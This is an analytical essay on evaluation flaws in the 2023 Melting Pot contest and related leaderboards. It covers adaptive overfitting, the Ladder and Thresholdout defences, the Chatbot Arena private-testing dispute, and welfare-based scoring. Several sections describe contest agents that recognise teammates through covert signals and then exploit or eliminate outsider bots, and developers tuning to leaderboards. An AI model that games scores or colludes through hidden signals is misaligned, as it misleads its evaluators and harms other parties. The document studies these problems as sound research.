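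One of their analyses used a statistical model to predict the scores of eight entries in the held-out scenarios. The model's only inputs were the entry, the game and whether the scenario had any of four labels: resident, visitor, "defense" (it calls for defensive play) and "flexibility" (it calls for adaptable behaviour). Scores run from 0 to 1. On scores left out of its training, the model had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.042 for always predicting each entry's own average. The game and a few coarse labels thus account for roughly 70 per cent of the variation around an entry's average.

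The held-out scenarios were therefore fairly predictable from one another. To compare them with the public ones, the organisers could train the same model on scores from the 22 public scenarios and use it to predict scores on the other 51. If the error stayed almost as low, the two sets probably made similar demands on these entries. That result wouldn't show how much of the entries' success came from tuning, because an agent with real skill at Clean Up would also have predictable scores there.

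The existing results may allow a more direct check, because every team in the final received a score in every held-out scenario. According to Ecosyste.ms, the developers released the contest's new scenarios and bots in June 2024 and added the results in the next version. Researchers who did not know the scores could rate how closely each held-out scenario resembles a public one. If tuning mattered, heavily tuned entries should lead the baselines by the most in the scenarios with the closest public counterparts. But the organisers aimed for similarity, so there may be few dissimilar scenarios to compare.

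A proper re-test would run the submitted agents on scenarios designed to differ from the validation scenarios. AICrowd packaged each entry with the software it needed, so the agents should still run if the packages survive, and the winning team's code is available online. The testers would first repeat the public and held-out scenarios with the same number of episodes for each, because the development phase's four episodes per scenario are too few for a precise comparison. They would also need the version of Melting Pot from the time of the contest results, since a later version replaced the incorrect bot in Clean Up and deleted the duplicate Territory scenario.

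The new scenarios should keep the four substrates and change the background players, some slightly and others greatly. For example, reciprocators in Clean Up might wait for four other cleaners, while another research group could supply bots made by a different method. The testers should choose these scenarios before they see how any entry performs in them. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, pick the ones that the winner fails.

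The testers would also have to separate overfitting from difficulty. The learning baselines from Melting Pot 2.0 can help because Agapiou and colleagues trained them without the test scenarios. Suppose entry A drops from 1.35 to 1.00 on the new set, while such a baseline drops from 0.80 to 0.75. Greater difficulty can plausibly explain about 0.05 of A's loss, and the remaining 0.30 probably reflects tuning. This comparison requires a scale that doesn't depend on the baseline. The testers could use random play as the lower end and newly trained exploiters as the upper end, after checking that each exploiter had learned to play its scenario well.

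The organisers' diagnosis would gain support if the heavily tuned entries' scores fell more than the baselines' scores, and if the drop grew as the bots became less familiar. A change in the order of the leading teams would show that the similarity between test and validation scenarios had affected the ranking as well as the scores. If the leaders kept their advantage even against the least familiar bots, their rules were more general than the organisers feared, and the uneven results across games would need another explanation.

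## What repeated leaderboard feedback adds

During the practice phase of the 2023 contest, entrants received scores on some of the hidden scenarios. These scores depended on the hidden bots, so they carried information about them. An entrant who keeps revising an agent in response to such scores can fit it to scenarios that nobody outside the organising team has seen, a process called *adaptive overfitting*.

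### How scores reveal a hidden set

In the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section, an agent meets the same bot repeatedly. An entrant who wants to know whether the hidden bots forgive a first defection can submit one agent that always cooperates and another that defects once and then cooperates. If the second agent scores higher, most of the bots forgive a first defection. The entrant can learn this about the bots' code from two submissions, provided that game has a separate score and the difference is larger than the noise. AICrowd's leaderboard did show scores at several levels of detail, according to Trivedi and colleagues.

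An entrant can use leaderboard scores to extract information about the hidden set without a theory of what it contains. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests in which entrants predict a hidden list of yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses and discards those that score below one half. For the final entry, the attacker takes a majority vote among the remaining lists on each label. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

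Blum and Hardt tried the attack with 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them for the public score. In this set-up, the final entry's public accuracy should reach about 57 per cent after 400 submissions, according to a rough calculation. Its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stays at 50 per cent, because the scores contained no information about them. The false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of labels behind the public score.

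### The best of many equal entries

Scores also mislead when an entrant simply submits many versions and keeps the best one. Suppose that *k* versions are equally good and that each score is the true value plus a normally distributed error $\varepsilon_i$ with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The winner's score is too high by the largest of the errors. For any positive number *t*,

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,t \max_i \varepsilon_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,t\varepsilon_i}\right] \;=\; k\,e^{\,t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

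The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest of several positive terms cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \;\le\; \frac{\ln k}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2\ln k}/\sigma$, and the bound is then $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$.

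For example, if a team submits 50 versions that all deserve a score of 0.95, with σ = 0.05, the best score will be too high by at most 0.14 on average. If the errors are independent, the actual average is about 0.11, so the team would typically see a top score of about 1.06 and believe it had beaten the best baseline.

This effect grows slowly with the number of versions tried. Going from 50 versions to 100 raises the bound only from 2.8σ to 3.0σ. In the label contest, picking the best of 400 random lists would give an average public accuracy of less than 53 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the majority vote. Entrants gain more by using the scores to build a new entry than by choosing among finished ones.

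### Submissions, episodes and the final ranking in Melting Pot

At two submissions a day, a Melting Pot team could compare 100 versions in 50 days of the development phase. With only four episodes per scenario, the highest score probably depended a good deal on luck, but the 80 new episodes in the final removed most of that luck.

Running more episodes does not remove an advantage that comes from tuning. Suppose that single-episode scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and that a team compares 20 equally good versions on the 12 practice scenarios. Suppose also that the team has tuned all 20 to the bots in those scenarios, which adds 0.15 to their scores. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

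| Episodes per scenario | Noise in the average score (σ) | Most that picking the best of 20 adds on average | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.039 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A rule that exploits a particular bot earns extra points in every episode with that bot. Playing 80 episodes instead of 4 therefore measures the advantage more precisely but does not remove it from the score.

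The practice phase gave teams a chance to gain this kind of advantage in the final, because the 12 practice scenarios made up about 24 per cent of the 51 in the final. If a team used the practice scores to gain 0.2 points on each of those 12 scenarios and nothing elsewhere, its average over all 51 would rise by about 0.05. If half of that gain per scenario carried over to the other 39, the average would rise by about 0.12. The organisers could have ranked the teams on only the 39 scenarios not used in practice, but the random error would have been about 14 per cent larger.

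The contest's results may show whether this happened. Because the 12 practice scenarios were drawn at random, they should be as hard on average as the other 39. If teams tuned their agents to the practice scores, their lead over the baselines should be larger on the practice scenarios. With only three practice scenarios per game, this comparison could detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

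Under the best-of-three rule, the formula limits a team's average gain from luck to about 1.5σ if its three entries are equally good. With the noise assumed above, σ is 0.009 over 51 scenarios of 80 episodes, so the gain is about 0.01. A team can gain more by selecting versions that suit different bots. The extra episodes do not reduce that gain, because it comes from real differences between the versions.

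### The Ladder

Organisers can limit adaptive overfitting by revealing less. Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests, divides the hidden test cases into a part for the public leaderboard and a part for the final ranking, which protects the final result but not the public one. Blum and Hardt proposed a method called the Ladder to keep the public leaderboard accurate as well. They define it for error rates, but it works in the same way for scores:

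1. The organiser chooses a step size η, for instance 0.02.
2. When a team submits an entry, the organiser computes its score on the hidden cases.
3. If this beats the team's best published score by more than η, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score.

Under the Ladder, a team whose entries score 0.70, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.735 would see 0.70 three times and then 0.74, so it would not learn that its second entry did slightly better than its third. The random-guess attack depends on such small differences, and most of the attacker's lists produce the same reply.

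If scores lie between 0 and 1, the published score can rise at most about 1/η times. All that a team learns is when the rises came and how large they were, which limits the number of courses the contest can take. Blum and Hardt list every entry that could appear in any of these courses and apply the usual statistical bound for entries chosen in advance to all of them at once. For a suitable step size, they prove that with high probability the published score differs from the true score of the best entry so far by at most the order of

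$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

after *k* submissions on *n* hidden cases. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if the entrants fix all their entries beforehand.

The proof assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and that scores lie in a fixed range. It covers only the best entry so far, so a team may never learn how good its other entries were. Applying the Ladder to each team separately also requires that no team opens extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the required number of hidden cases grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

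These guarantees are of little use for a set as small as Melting Pot's. With 12 scenarios, 20 submissions and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem allows an error larger than the whole range from 0 to 1, whatever the step size. Counting the 240 practice episodes as separate cases does not solve the problem, because the theorem would then apply to future episodes in the same 12 scenarios, while the organisers want to know about new scenarios.

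The Ladder may still work better in practice than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size, publishing a new score only if the improvement over the previous best exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two entries. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the resulting rankings were very close to Kaggle's. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test shows that the Ladder barely changes rankings that are already reliable. The evidence that it resists manipulation comes from the simulated attack, where its bias was small.

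### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, address the same problem for an analyst who has a training set and wants to check many ideas against one holdout set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each question as follows:

1. It computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training answer.
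3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

In a contest, the public scenarios could serve as the training set. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. A team that scores 1.20 on the public scenarios and 1.18 on the hidden set would see 1.20, which it already knew, because the two scores differ by less than the threshold. If its next version scores 1.40 on the public scenarios and 1.05 on the hidden set, the team would see the hidden score with noise added, perhaps 1.07, and the budget would shrink. The team would learn that its latest changes did not carry over, but the noise would hide the exact score it would need to fit the hidden set.

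The method relies on differential privacy, a property originally developed to protect personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any single record barely changes the probabilities of its answers. An analyst who sees only such answers can learn little about the quirks of a particular holdout set.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer will be within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The holdout cases must be independent draws from the distribution of interest, but the training set can be anything. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them concern results that overfit the training set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of questions about overfit results can grow only with the square of the holdout set's size.

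In one of their experiments, an ordinary holdout set greatly overstated a classifier's accuracy. They generated 10,000 variables with no relation to a random yes-or-no label, and split the data into training and holdout sets of 10,000 cases each. The analyst picked 500 variables that appeared to correlate with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the same holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was wrong by at most about 0.04, the threshold used in the experiment. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier with Thresholdout.

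The experiments used less noise than the proof requires. Taken literally, the theorem's constants require more than a million holdout cases to answer 20 questions with a tolerance of 0.1, a budget of one and 95 per cent confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, but the formal guarantee would not cover a contest with a few dozen scenarios.

Thresholdout would also work poorly with the advice to make hidden scenarios more varied. If the hidden scenarios differ from the public ones, the two scores will often be far apart even for an entrant who hasn't exploited the score, and the budget will soon run out. If the scenarios are alike, the budget lasts longer, but even an accurate score measures performance against only one kind of bot.

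### Why Kaggle and ImageNet showed little overfitting

Two large studies in 2019 found little adaptive overfitting, although researchers had expected it to be widespread when these methods appeared. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final scores across 120 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested models on new images collected by the original ImageNet procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. The paper concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of reusing the old test set were not the main cause of the drop.

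Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation. Entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves, because they ignore the small differences that an attacker would exploit.

I would not rely on these results for a contest like Melting Pot, mainly because it has so few test cases. Each of the 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test counts for 0.002 per cent of the score, so a trick that works on one image gains almost nothing. In Melting Pot's practice phase, each scenario counted for a twelfth of the score. A trick that works in one scenario can therefore look like a clear improvement, so a careful entrant would keep it and the Ladder would publish the improved score.

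Interaction between players makes such tricks easier to find. An entrant can control a bot that starts cleaning when it sees others clean, whereas an image does not respond to the classifier. Changing one rule in the entrant's agent can alter the behaviour of several bots for the rest of a game, and bots from the same family will also respond to that change in other scenarios.

Image classifiers also tend to resemble one another. In the photo contest, Blum and Hardt found that the best submissions failed on roughly the same images. When entries make similar errors, luck adds less to the best score than the formula allows for independent entries. Hand-written agents can differ much more, for instance when one cooperates and another always defects.

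However, the practice phase lasted only ten days. If the limit of two submissions a day still applied, each team could make only 20 entries, far fewer than the attacks above require. Entrants also had the full code of the public scenarios, from which they could learn more than from a score. I therefore suspect that the winners gained less from practice scores than from their work on the public scenarios, but nobody has published a comparison of the two.

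### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025, repeated feedback became a public controversy over Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each system. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer with models on the leaderboard.

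To measure the benefit of submitting more than once, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the leaderboard's operators. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this. It maintained that the policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. LMArena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points and that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

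The intervals for the identical copies were roughly 20 points either way, which corresponds to a σ of about 11 if they are 95 per cent intervals. Two equal models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The selection formula gives the best of 27 equal models a gain of about 22 points from luck. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 models implies a σ of about 5, which is plausible if each model collects more votes.

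These figures are all far below the 100-point gain that Singh and colleagues mention in one summary of their simulation. That summary gives the gain for only 10 versions, which is inconsistent with their main text, where 20 versions produce a gain of about 50 points. LMArena also objected that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between the simulated versions arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points is possible only if voters actually like some versions more than others.

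Collecting new votes does not remove a real difference of this kind, just as running more episodes does not remove the effect of tuning. LMArena considers it a benefit that developers can use private testing to find their best model. That is fair if the site's voters represent the people who will use the model. Otherwise, private testing selects the version these voters like best, and the rating overstates how good it is for other users.

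Developers can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training from 0 to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how much a rating on the live site would rise. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can improve on one kind of question without improving much in general.

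The site, now called Arena, still allows private testing. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets every developer test several versions of a model before release. If a model was tested privately, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. The new votes address luck in the earlier ones, but developers can still adapt to the site's users, because Arena gives them their private results and conversation data for improving the models.

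Later research suggests that many positions on such leaderboards are uncertain even without private testing. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM could change the top model in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by removing two of them. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three of the gaps passed an ordinary significance test, before any correction for hidden attempts.

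The same work explains why the number of private versions is a poor predictor of the advantage they bring. Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so their errors are strongly correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bound on the selection effect becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)\ln k}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bound compared with independent errors. Outsiders usually know neither the correlation nor the number of versions, so they can't correct a published score exactly.

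*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the bias from published results. It splits a benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, ranks the models on one half and scores them again on the other. Across 200 such splits per benchmark, a statistical correction removed most of the bias in the leaders' scores. Researchers could try the same split on the 2023 Melting Pot results, which contain scores for 23 teams in 51 scenarios. This would show how much the winner's lead depends on which scenarios were drawn, but only among scenarios of the kind the organisers had already built.

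## Scoring only the entrant's own agents

The 2023 Melting Pot contest scored entries only on the rewards of the entrant's own agents. An entry could therefore climb the ranking by taking reward from the organisers' players, even if it destroyed part of that reward in the process. Organisers can protect a ranking from overfitting by hiding scenarios and limiting how many scores entrants receive, but neither measure changes which rewards are counted.

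### Where focal return and social welfare part

Suppose a scenario has *m* focal players and *n* background players. Write $\bar{R}$ for the focal per-capita return and $\bar{B}$ for the average reward of the background players. Social welfare is then

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{m+n} R_i = m\bar{R} + n\bar{B}.$$

Trivedi and colleagues used this sum to define cooperative behaviour. Focal return rises while welfare falls when the focal agents gain less than the background players lose in total.

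In a hypothetical game with eight focal agents and one outsider, every player earns 100, so focal return is 100 and welfare is 900. If the focal agents eliminate the outsider at the start and take over its land, 20 of the 100 points it would have earned are lost, and the eight agents share the other 80. Each now earns 110, so the entry's score rises by 10 per cent although welfare falls to 880.

The attack would raise the score even if it wasted far more. If the focal agents take an amount *L* from outsiders, keep a share *f* of it, and the rest is lost, focal return rises by *fL*/*m* and welfare falls by (1 − *f*)*L*. If 99 of the 100 points were lost, each focal agent would still gain an eighth of a point.

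When most of the group are teammates, such attacks raise the team's score only if the agents can identify the outsiders. Suppose an agent in the same game picks its target at random, and the team again recovers 80 points from the victim. Attacking the outsider gains the team 80 points, and attacking a teammate loses it 20. Seven of the eight possible targets are teammates, so a random attack loses the team 7.5 points on average. An agent alone among eight outsiders can attack at random without the risk of hitting a teammate.

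In the Prisoner's Dilemma, entrants have a similar reason to treat the two groups differently. Two focal agents that cooperate earn 3 each, but if one defects, their average drops to 2.5. A focal agent that defects against an outsider that cooperates earns 5 instead of 3, although the pair's total falls from 6 to 5. As long as the outsider does not retaliate, the entrant scores highest with agents that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. MeltingTeam had called this the ideal strategy but could not train its agents to tell the groups apart.

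### How entries recognised their own agents

*In-group recognition* means that agents from one entry identify each other and treat outsiders differently. The teams that wrote rules by hand could build it in directly, and the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how several did.

In Territory: Rooms, players can paint walls from a distance with a "claiming beam". The winning team, Marlshmallows, had its agents begin each game by turning and firing this beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour did not perform the sequence, the agents took it for a background player. An agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the team added a rule that when two players first saw each other later in the game, each had to fire its beam. Because an agent has only eight others to greet, the team's agents also classed anyone they saw firing more than eight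 times as an outsider.

The agents then claimed free walls and walls held by background players. From step 70 they broke into other rooms to find more walls. When they could reach a background player, they tried to bring it within firing range and retreated while their weapon recharged.

Qin and colleagues, the runners-up, used their own signal in this game. Their agents first painted only the middle of the wall in each of the four directions and looked for neighbours doing the same. The team thought that players should be "extremely aggressive", since an eliminated player never returns, but it also saw that its own agents would lose a lot by attacking each other.

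In Allelopathic Harvest, the team planned for its agents to signal by turning blue, a colour few other players would choose, once the berries were all one colour. The mix-up between the colour codes for red and blue spoiled the team's results in this game and probably disabled the signal too.

The hand-written rules that monkey_king describes for Territory: Rooms, however, include no signal. Its agents painted their own room, watched for intruders and retaliated, and invaded other rooms only after 200 steps.

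In Clean Up, recognition helped agents divide up the work. They had to do this during the game because the organisers drew focal players independently and in varying numbers. Marlshmallows' agents walked to the west wall and stood side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others in the line became harvesters. Any agent that had not reached the wall by then also became a cleaner.

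The appendix also describes focal agents that lined up to identify each other and then exploited the bots. In this Clean Up scenario, the bots start cleaning the river once a focal agent does. The focal agents cleaned just enough to get the bots started, then ate apples for the rest of the game. The organisers note that the outcome is not necessarily antisocial. A clean river makes apples grow for everybody, so welfare may be high even though the bots do all the work.

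A case from the contest videos is harder to defend. Trivedi and colleagues show two focal agents that kill the only background agent and then share the territory. They don't name the team or the game, but the game seems most likely to be Territory: Rooms. If so, there were eight focal agents and one outsider, as in the invented example. The videos don't show how much the killing raised the score or lowered the total.

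### What the background returns show

The low background returns that troubled the organisers were lowest among the hand-written entries. After comparing the 12 leading teams, the organisers concluded that the focal agents cooperated within their own group but not with the other agents.

Low returns for the background bots are, by themselves, weak evidence that an entry harmed them. Territory: Rooms has a limited number of walls, so an agent that claims them faster leaves fewer for its neighbours even if it attacks nobody. Some bots also earn little whichever agents they play with, such as a bot that does nothing, or one that cleans the river regardless of what others do and so has less time to eat. Comparing what the same bots earn in the same scenario alongside different entries would be more informative. If they earn 60 beside most entries and 10 beside one, that entry is probably harming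 them.

The comparison also shows why the ranking could not reveal the problem. Each entry played only with the organisers' bots, and none of those bots used its signal. The bots in the public scenarios existed before the teams invented their signals, and the held-out bots came from the same process. Entrants could also run the public bots themselves to check that none performed the signal by accident.

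More varied bots would not have helped much, because a secret signal excludes every bot that lacks it, however that bot behaves otherwise. Variety helps more against a rule that exploits a bot's patience, since that rule fails when the bot is less patient. In the earlier model, *k* stays close to 1 on any set of bots without the signal. Scores on the validation and held-out scenarios can therefore match perfectly even though the entry cooperates only with its own agents.

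### The Southampton team in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Teams had exploited in-group recognition long before Melting Pot. In 2004, organisers recreated Robert Axelrod's iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, in which each program plays many rounds against every other. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with agents that "collude, rather than compete". The rules forbade outside communication, so the agents identified each other by playing a specific sequence of moves at the start of each game.

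*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes a team of programs in which one was the leader and the others were ordinary members. When a member recognised the leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member none. Members cooperated with each other and always defected against outsiders. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, copying the opponent's last move.

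In one version of the tournament, random errors changed some of the moves, which could garble the signal. If each move goes wrong with probability *γ* and the signal has *L* moves, two team players recognise each other with probability

$$P = (1-\gamma)^{2L},$$

because both have to play all *L* moves correctly. With *γ* = 0.1 and a signal of three moves, this is only 0.53. The team solved the problem with error-correcting codes, which add extra moves so that the receiver can repair mistakes. One code spreads a five-bit signal over 15 moves and tolerates up to three errors, which raises the probability of recognition to 0.89. It uses up 15 rounds of a game that lasts 200 in their experiments.

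Rogers and colleagues tested a leader and four members against 18 standard strategies. On its own, tit-for-tat came sixth among the 18 when there was noise. With four members helping, the leader earned 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.22 for the best competitor, and the team won 96 per cent of the tournaments, even though the leader's way of playing against outsiders had not improved.

The team submitted four groups of 28 programs to the 2004 contest. Slany and Kienreich note in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that these 112 programs were just over half of the 223 in the field. In the league without noise, the winning leader scored 117,057 points and the best entry outside any team scored 100,611.

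Melting Pot's score blocks part of this trick. It averages over all focal agents, so an entrant gains nothing by having some of them give up points to a leader. A pair that did this would earn 5 points in total instead of 6. The organisers also decide how many focal agents take part, so an entrant can't win by adding more of them. But the score still rewards agents that recognise their teammates and exploit everyone else.

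LLM 20 Questions, a 2024 Kaggle contest, offered a similar opportunity. As *A Kaggle Competition Approach with Large Language Models* explains, entrants built agents that asked or answered yes-or-no questions to find a secret keyword within 20 turns. If the asker and the answerer share a convention, the asker can open with an agreed question and then ask whether the keyword comes before a given word in the alphabet. Each answer halves the list of possible keywords, so the asker can search about 524,000 words in 19 questions without understanding what they mean.

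This participant mentions no such agreement, so the account is evidence only that the format made an agreement worthwhile. The participant does describe an agent that relied on a language model alone and did not lead the competition, and says the hardware limits favoured entries built on other methods. Ranking agents by successful guesses could not have separated skill at asking questions from use of a shared convention.

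### Gaming or legitimate coordination

The Melting Pot teams did not break the rules. The contest banned communication between agents "apart from using the actions to implicitly communicate", and firing a beam at a newcomer reasonably falls under that exception. The organisers also listed coalition formation among the cooperative behaviours they expected in three of the four games. Slany and Kienreich defend the Prisoner's Dilemma teams on the same grounds, arguing that it would have been strange to reject strategies that worked together when the organisers had explicitly allowed them.

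Recognising allies is also part of cooperating well. The organisers wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, and an agent that trusts everybody is easy to exploit. In resident mode, much of the score depends on how well teammates work together. Rogers and colleagues compare their approach to kin selection in biology, in which animals help those they recognise as relatives.

The objection is that a secret signal identifies relatives but doesn't show how any agent behaves. An agent that relies on it will attack a peaceful stranger and trust a hostile one that happens to know the signal. The organisers wanted agents that cooperate widely, and an agent that cooperates only with its own copies has about the narrowest range of partners possible. They also listed "resisting temptation" as a behaviour that Territory: Rooms should bring out, and an agent that kills the only outsider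 for its land clearly fails to resist.

How the agents use the recognition matters most. Marlshmallows' agents lined up to divide the cleaning, which solved a coordination problem without harming anyone, whereas agents that use a signal to choose whom to eliminate gain by harming outsiders. The contest score counts both as equally good play. Entrants can't be blamed for optimising the score they were given, but their results are poor evidence of the ability the contest was meant to measure.

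### Counting the background players' rewards

Trivedi and colleagues suggest studying background return as a secondary measure because it would reveal side effects that harm the background agents but not the focal agents. They add that it could indicate how trained agents might affect people.

The simplest way to use the outsiders' average, $\bar{B}$, in a ranking is to score entries by $\bar{R} + \lambda\bar{B}$, where *λ* is the weight on that average. In the invented example, killing the outsider raises $\bar{R}$ by 10 and lowers $\bar{B}$ by 100, so the attack lowers the entry's score once *λ* exceeds 0.1. If *λ* = *n*/*m*, which is 0.125 in the example, the score ranks outcomes in the same order as social welfare.

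If the organisers set *λ* too high, entrants can raise their scores by having their agents give points away, even when most of those points are lost. With *λ* = 1, the one outsider counts as much as all eight focal agents combined. Suppose each focal agent gives up 10 points and 70 per cent of the total is lost in the transfer. The outsider gains 24 points and each focal agent loses 10, so the score rises from 200 to 214 while welfare falls from 900 to 844.

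Using welfare itself as the score avoids this distortion but can reward agents for letting themselves be exploited. In one of the public Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, the visiting bots always defect. If a focal agent also defects, it and the bot each earn 1, for a total of 2. If the focal agent cooperates, it earns nothing and the bot earns 5. Welfare is therefore highest when the focal agent cooperates in every meeting. An entrant could win such scenarios with agents that never defend themselves, which is the opposite of what the organisers wanted.

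The organisers could instead keep focal return as the score and require that the bots earn at least as much as they do beside a baseline agent. Entrants would then have no reason to make sacrifices for hostile bots, but they would gain by leaving the bots exactly at the minimum and taking everything above it. The minimum also would not protect a bot that earns nothing beside the baseline. An entry could probably eliminate the idle bots in Territory: Rooms, for example, without measurably affecting background return.

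### Using several measures of welfare

A sum of rewards doesn't depend on how the players divide them. If the focal agents take half of the outsider's 100 points and nothing is lost, welfare is still 900. Trivedi and colleagues mention two alternatives that do depend on the division. *Rawlsian welfare* is the reward of the worst-off player. *Nash welfare* is the product of the players' rewards, so it falls sharply if anyone gets very little. The table below gives Nash welfare as a geometric mean, the ninth root of the product, to put it on the same scale as the other measures. The last row is another invented case, in which the focal agents become much more productive and the outsider loses a little.

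| Outcome for eight focal agents and one outsider | Focal return | Sum | Worst-off player | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone earns 100 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Outsider eliminated, 20 points lost | 110 | 880 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the outsider's reward taken, nothing lost | 106.25 | 900 | 50 | 97.7 |
| Focal agents earn 130, outsider 90 | 130 | 1,130 | 90 | 124.8 |

The elimination lowers all three welfare measures, the theft without waste lowers only the Rawlsian and Nash measures, and the last outcome lowers only the Rawlsian measure. An organiser who uses several measures therefore has to decide what to do when they conflict, and entrants will adapt to that decision. If the ranking uses a weighted average, for example, entrants will aim to raise that average, and one may find that a large gain in productivity outweighs some mistreatment of the outsider.

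Each measure also has a weakness. Under the Rawlsian measure, entrants can concentrate on the poorest player and neglect the rest, since raising the other eight from 100 to 200 adds nothing to the score. If the poorest player is a bot that does nothing and earns nothing, every entry scores zero on both the Rawlsian and the Nash measure, so neither can be used to rank them. Nash welfare is also meaningless when returns are negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

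Publishing the measures side by side would avoid the problem of choosing weights and let readers see how each entry affected its partners. Entrants would still have an incentive to exploit outsiders if the prize depended on focal return alone.

### Partners that copy the signal

Welfare measures can show that outsiders did badly but not why. To find out whether an entry depends on a secret signal, the organisers could watch its agents play, record their opening moves and build bots that copy them. Each bot would need two versions that differ only in whether they give the signal. If both versions cooperate equally well but the one without the signal earns much less, the entry is responding to the signal.

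The copying bots could also exploit the agents that trust them. An entry that treats every bot with the right opening moves as a teammate would lose points to these impostors, while one that keeps judging partners by their behaviour would lose less. Building separate bots for each team and game would take a lot of work, and scores would not be comparable if some teams faced better impostors than others. The organisers may therefore do better to use the test to check the leading entries than to include it in the main score.

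Entrants could respond with signals that are harder to copy. The Southampton agents already kept monitoring supposed teammates after the greeting, and defected against any that defected more often than random errors would explain. The leader and the members also used different signals, so an opponent could not learn the leader's signal by meeting a member.

In Slany and Kienreich's entry, the leader and its helpers repeated a short exchange of moves throughout the game. In each exchange, the leader signalled how many moves, from 8 to 26, they would wait before the next one. A bot that replays a recorded opening would fail at the second exchange. An entrant could likewise defeat the copying bots in Melting Pot by making the signal depend on the time or on what the other agent has just done. The organisers would then have to work out the rule behind the signal.

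Searching the program for the rule is not always practical either. Slany and Kienreich prove that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one will end up exploiting the other in an agreed pattern. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. The result matters less in a contest with time limits, because the organisers can play each game to its end. The practical difficulty is finding the partner and situation that trigger the hidden behaviour.

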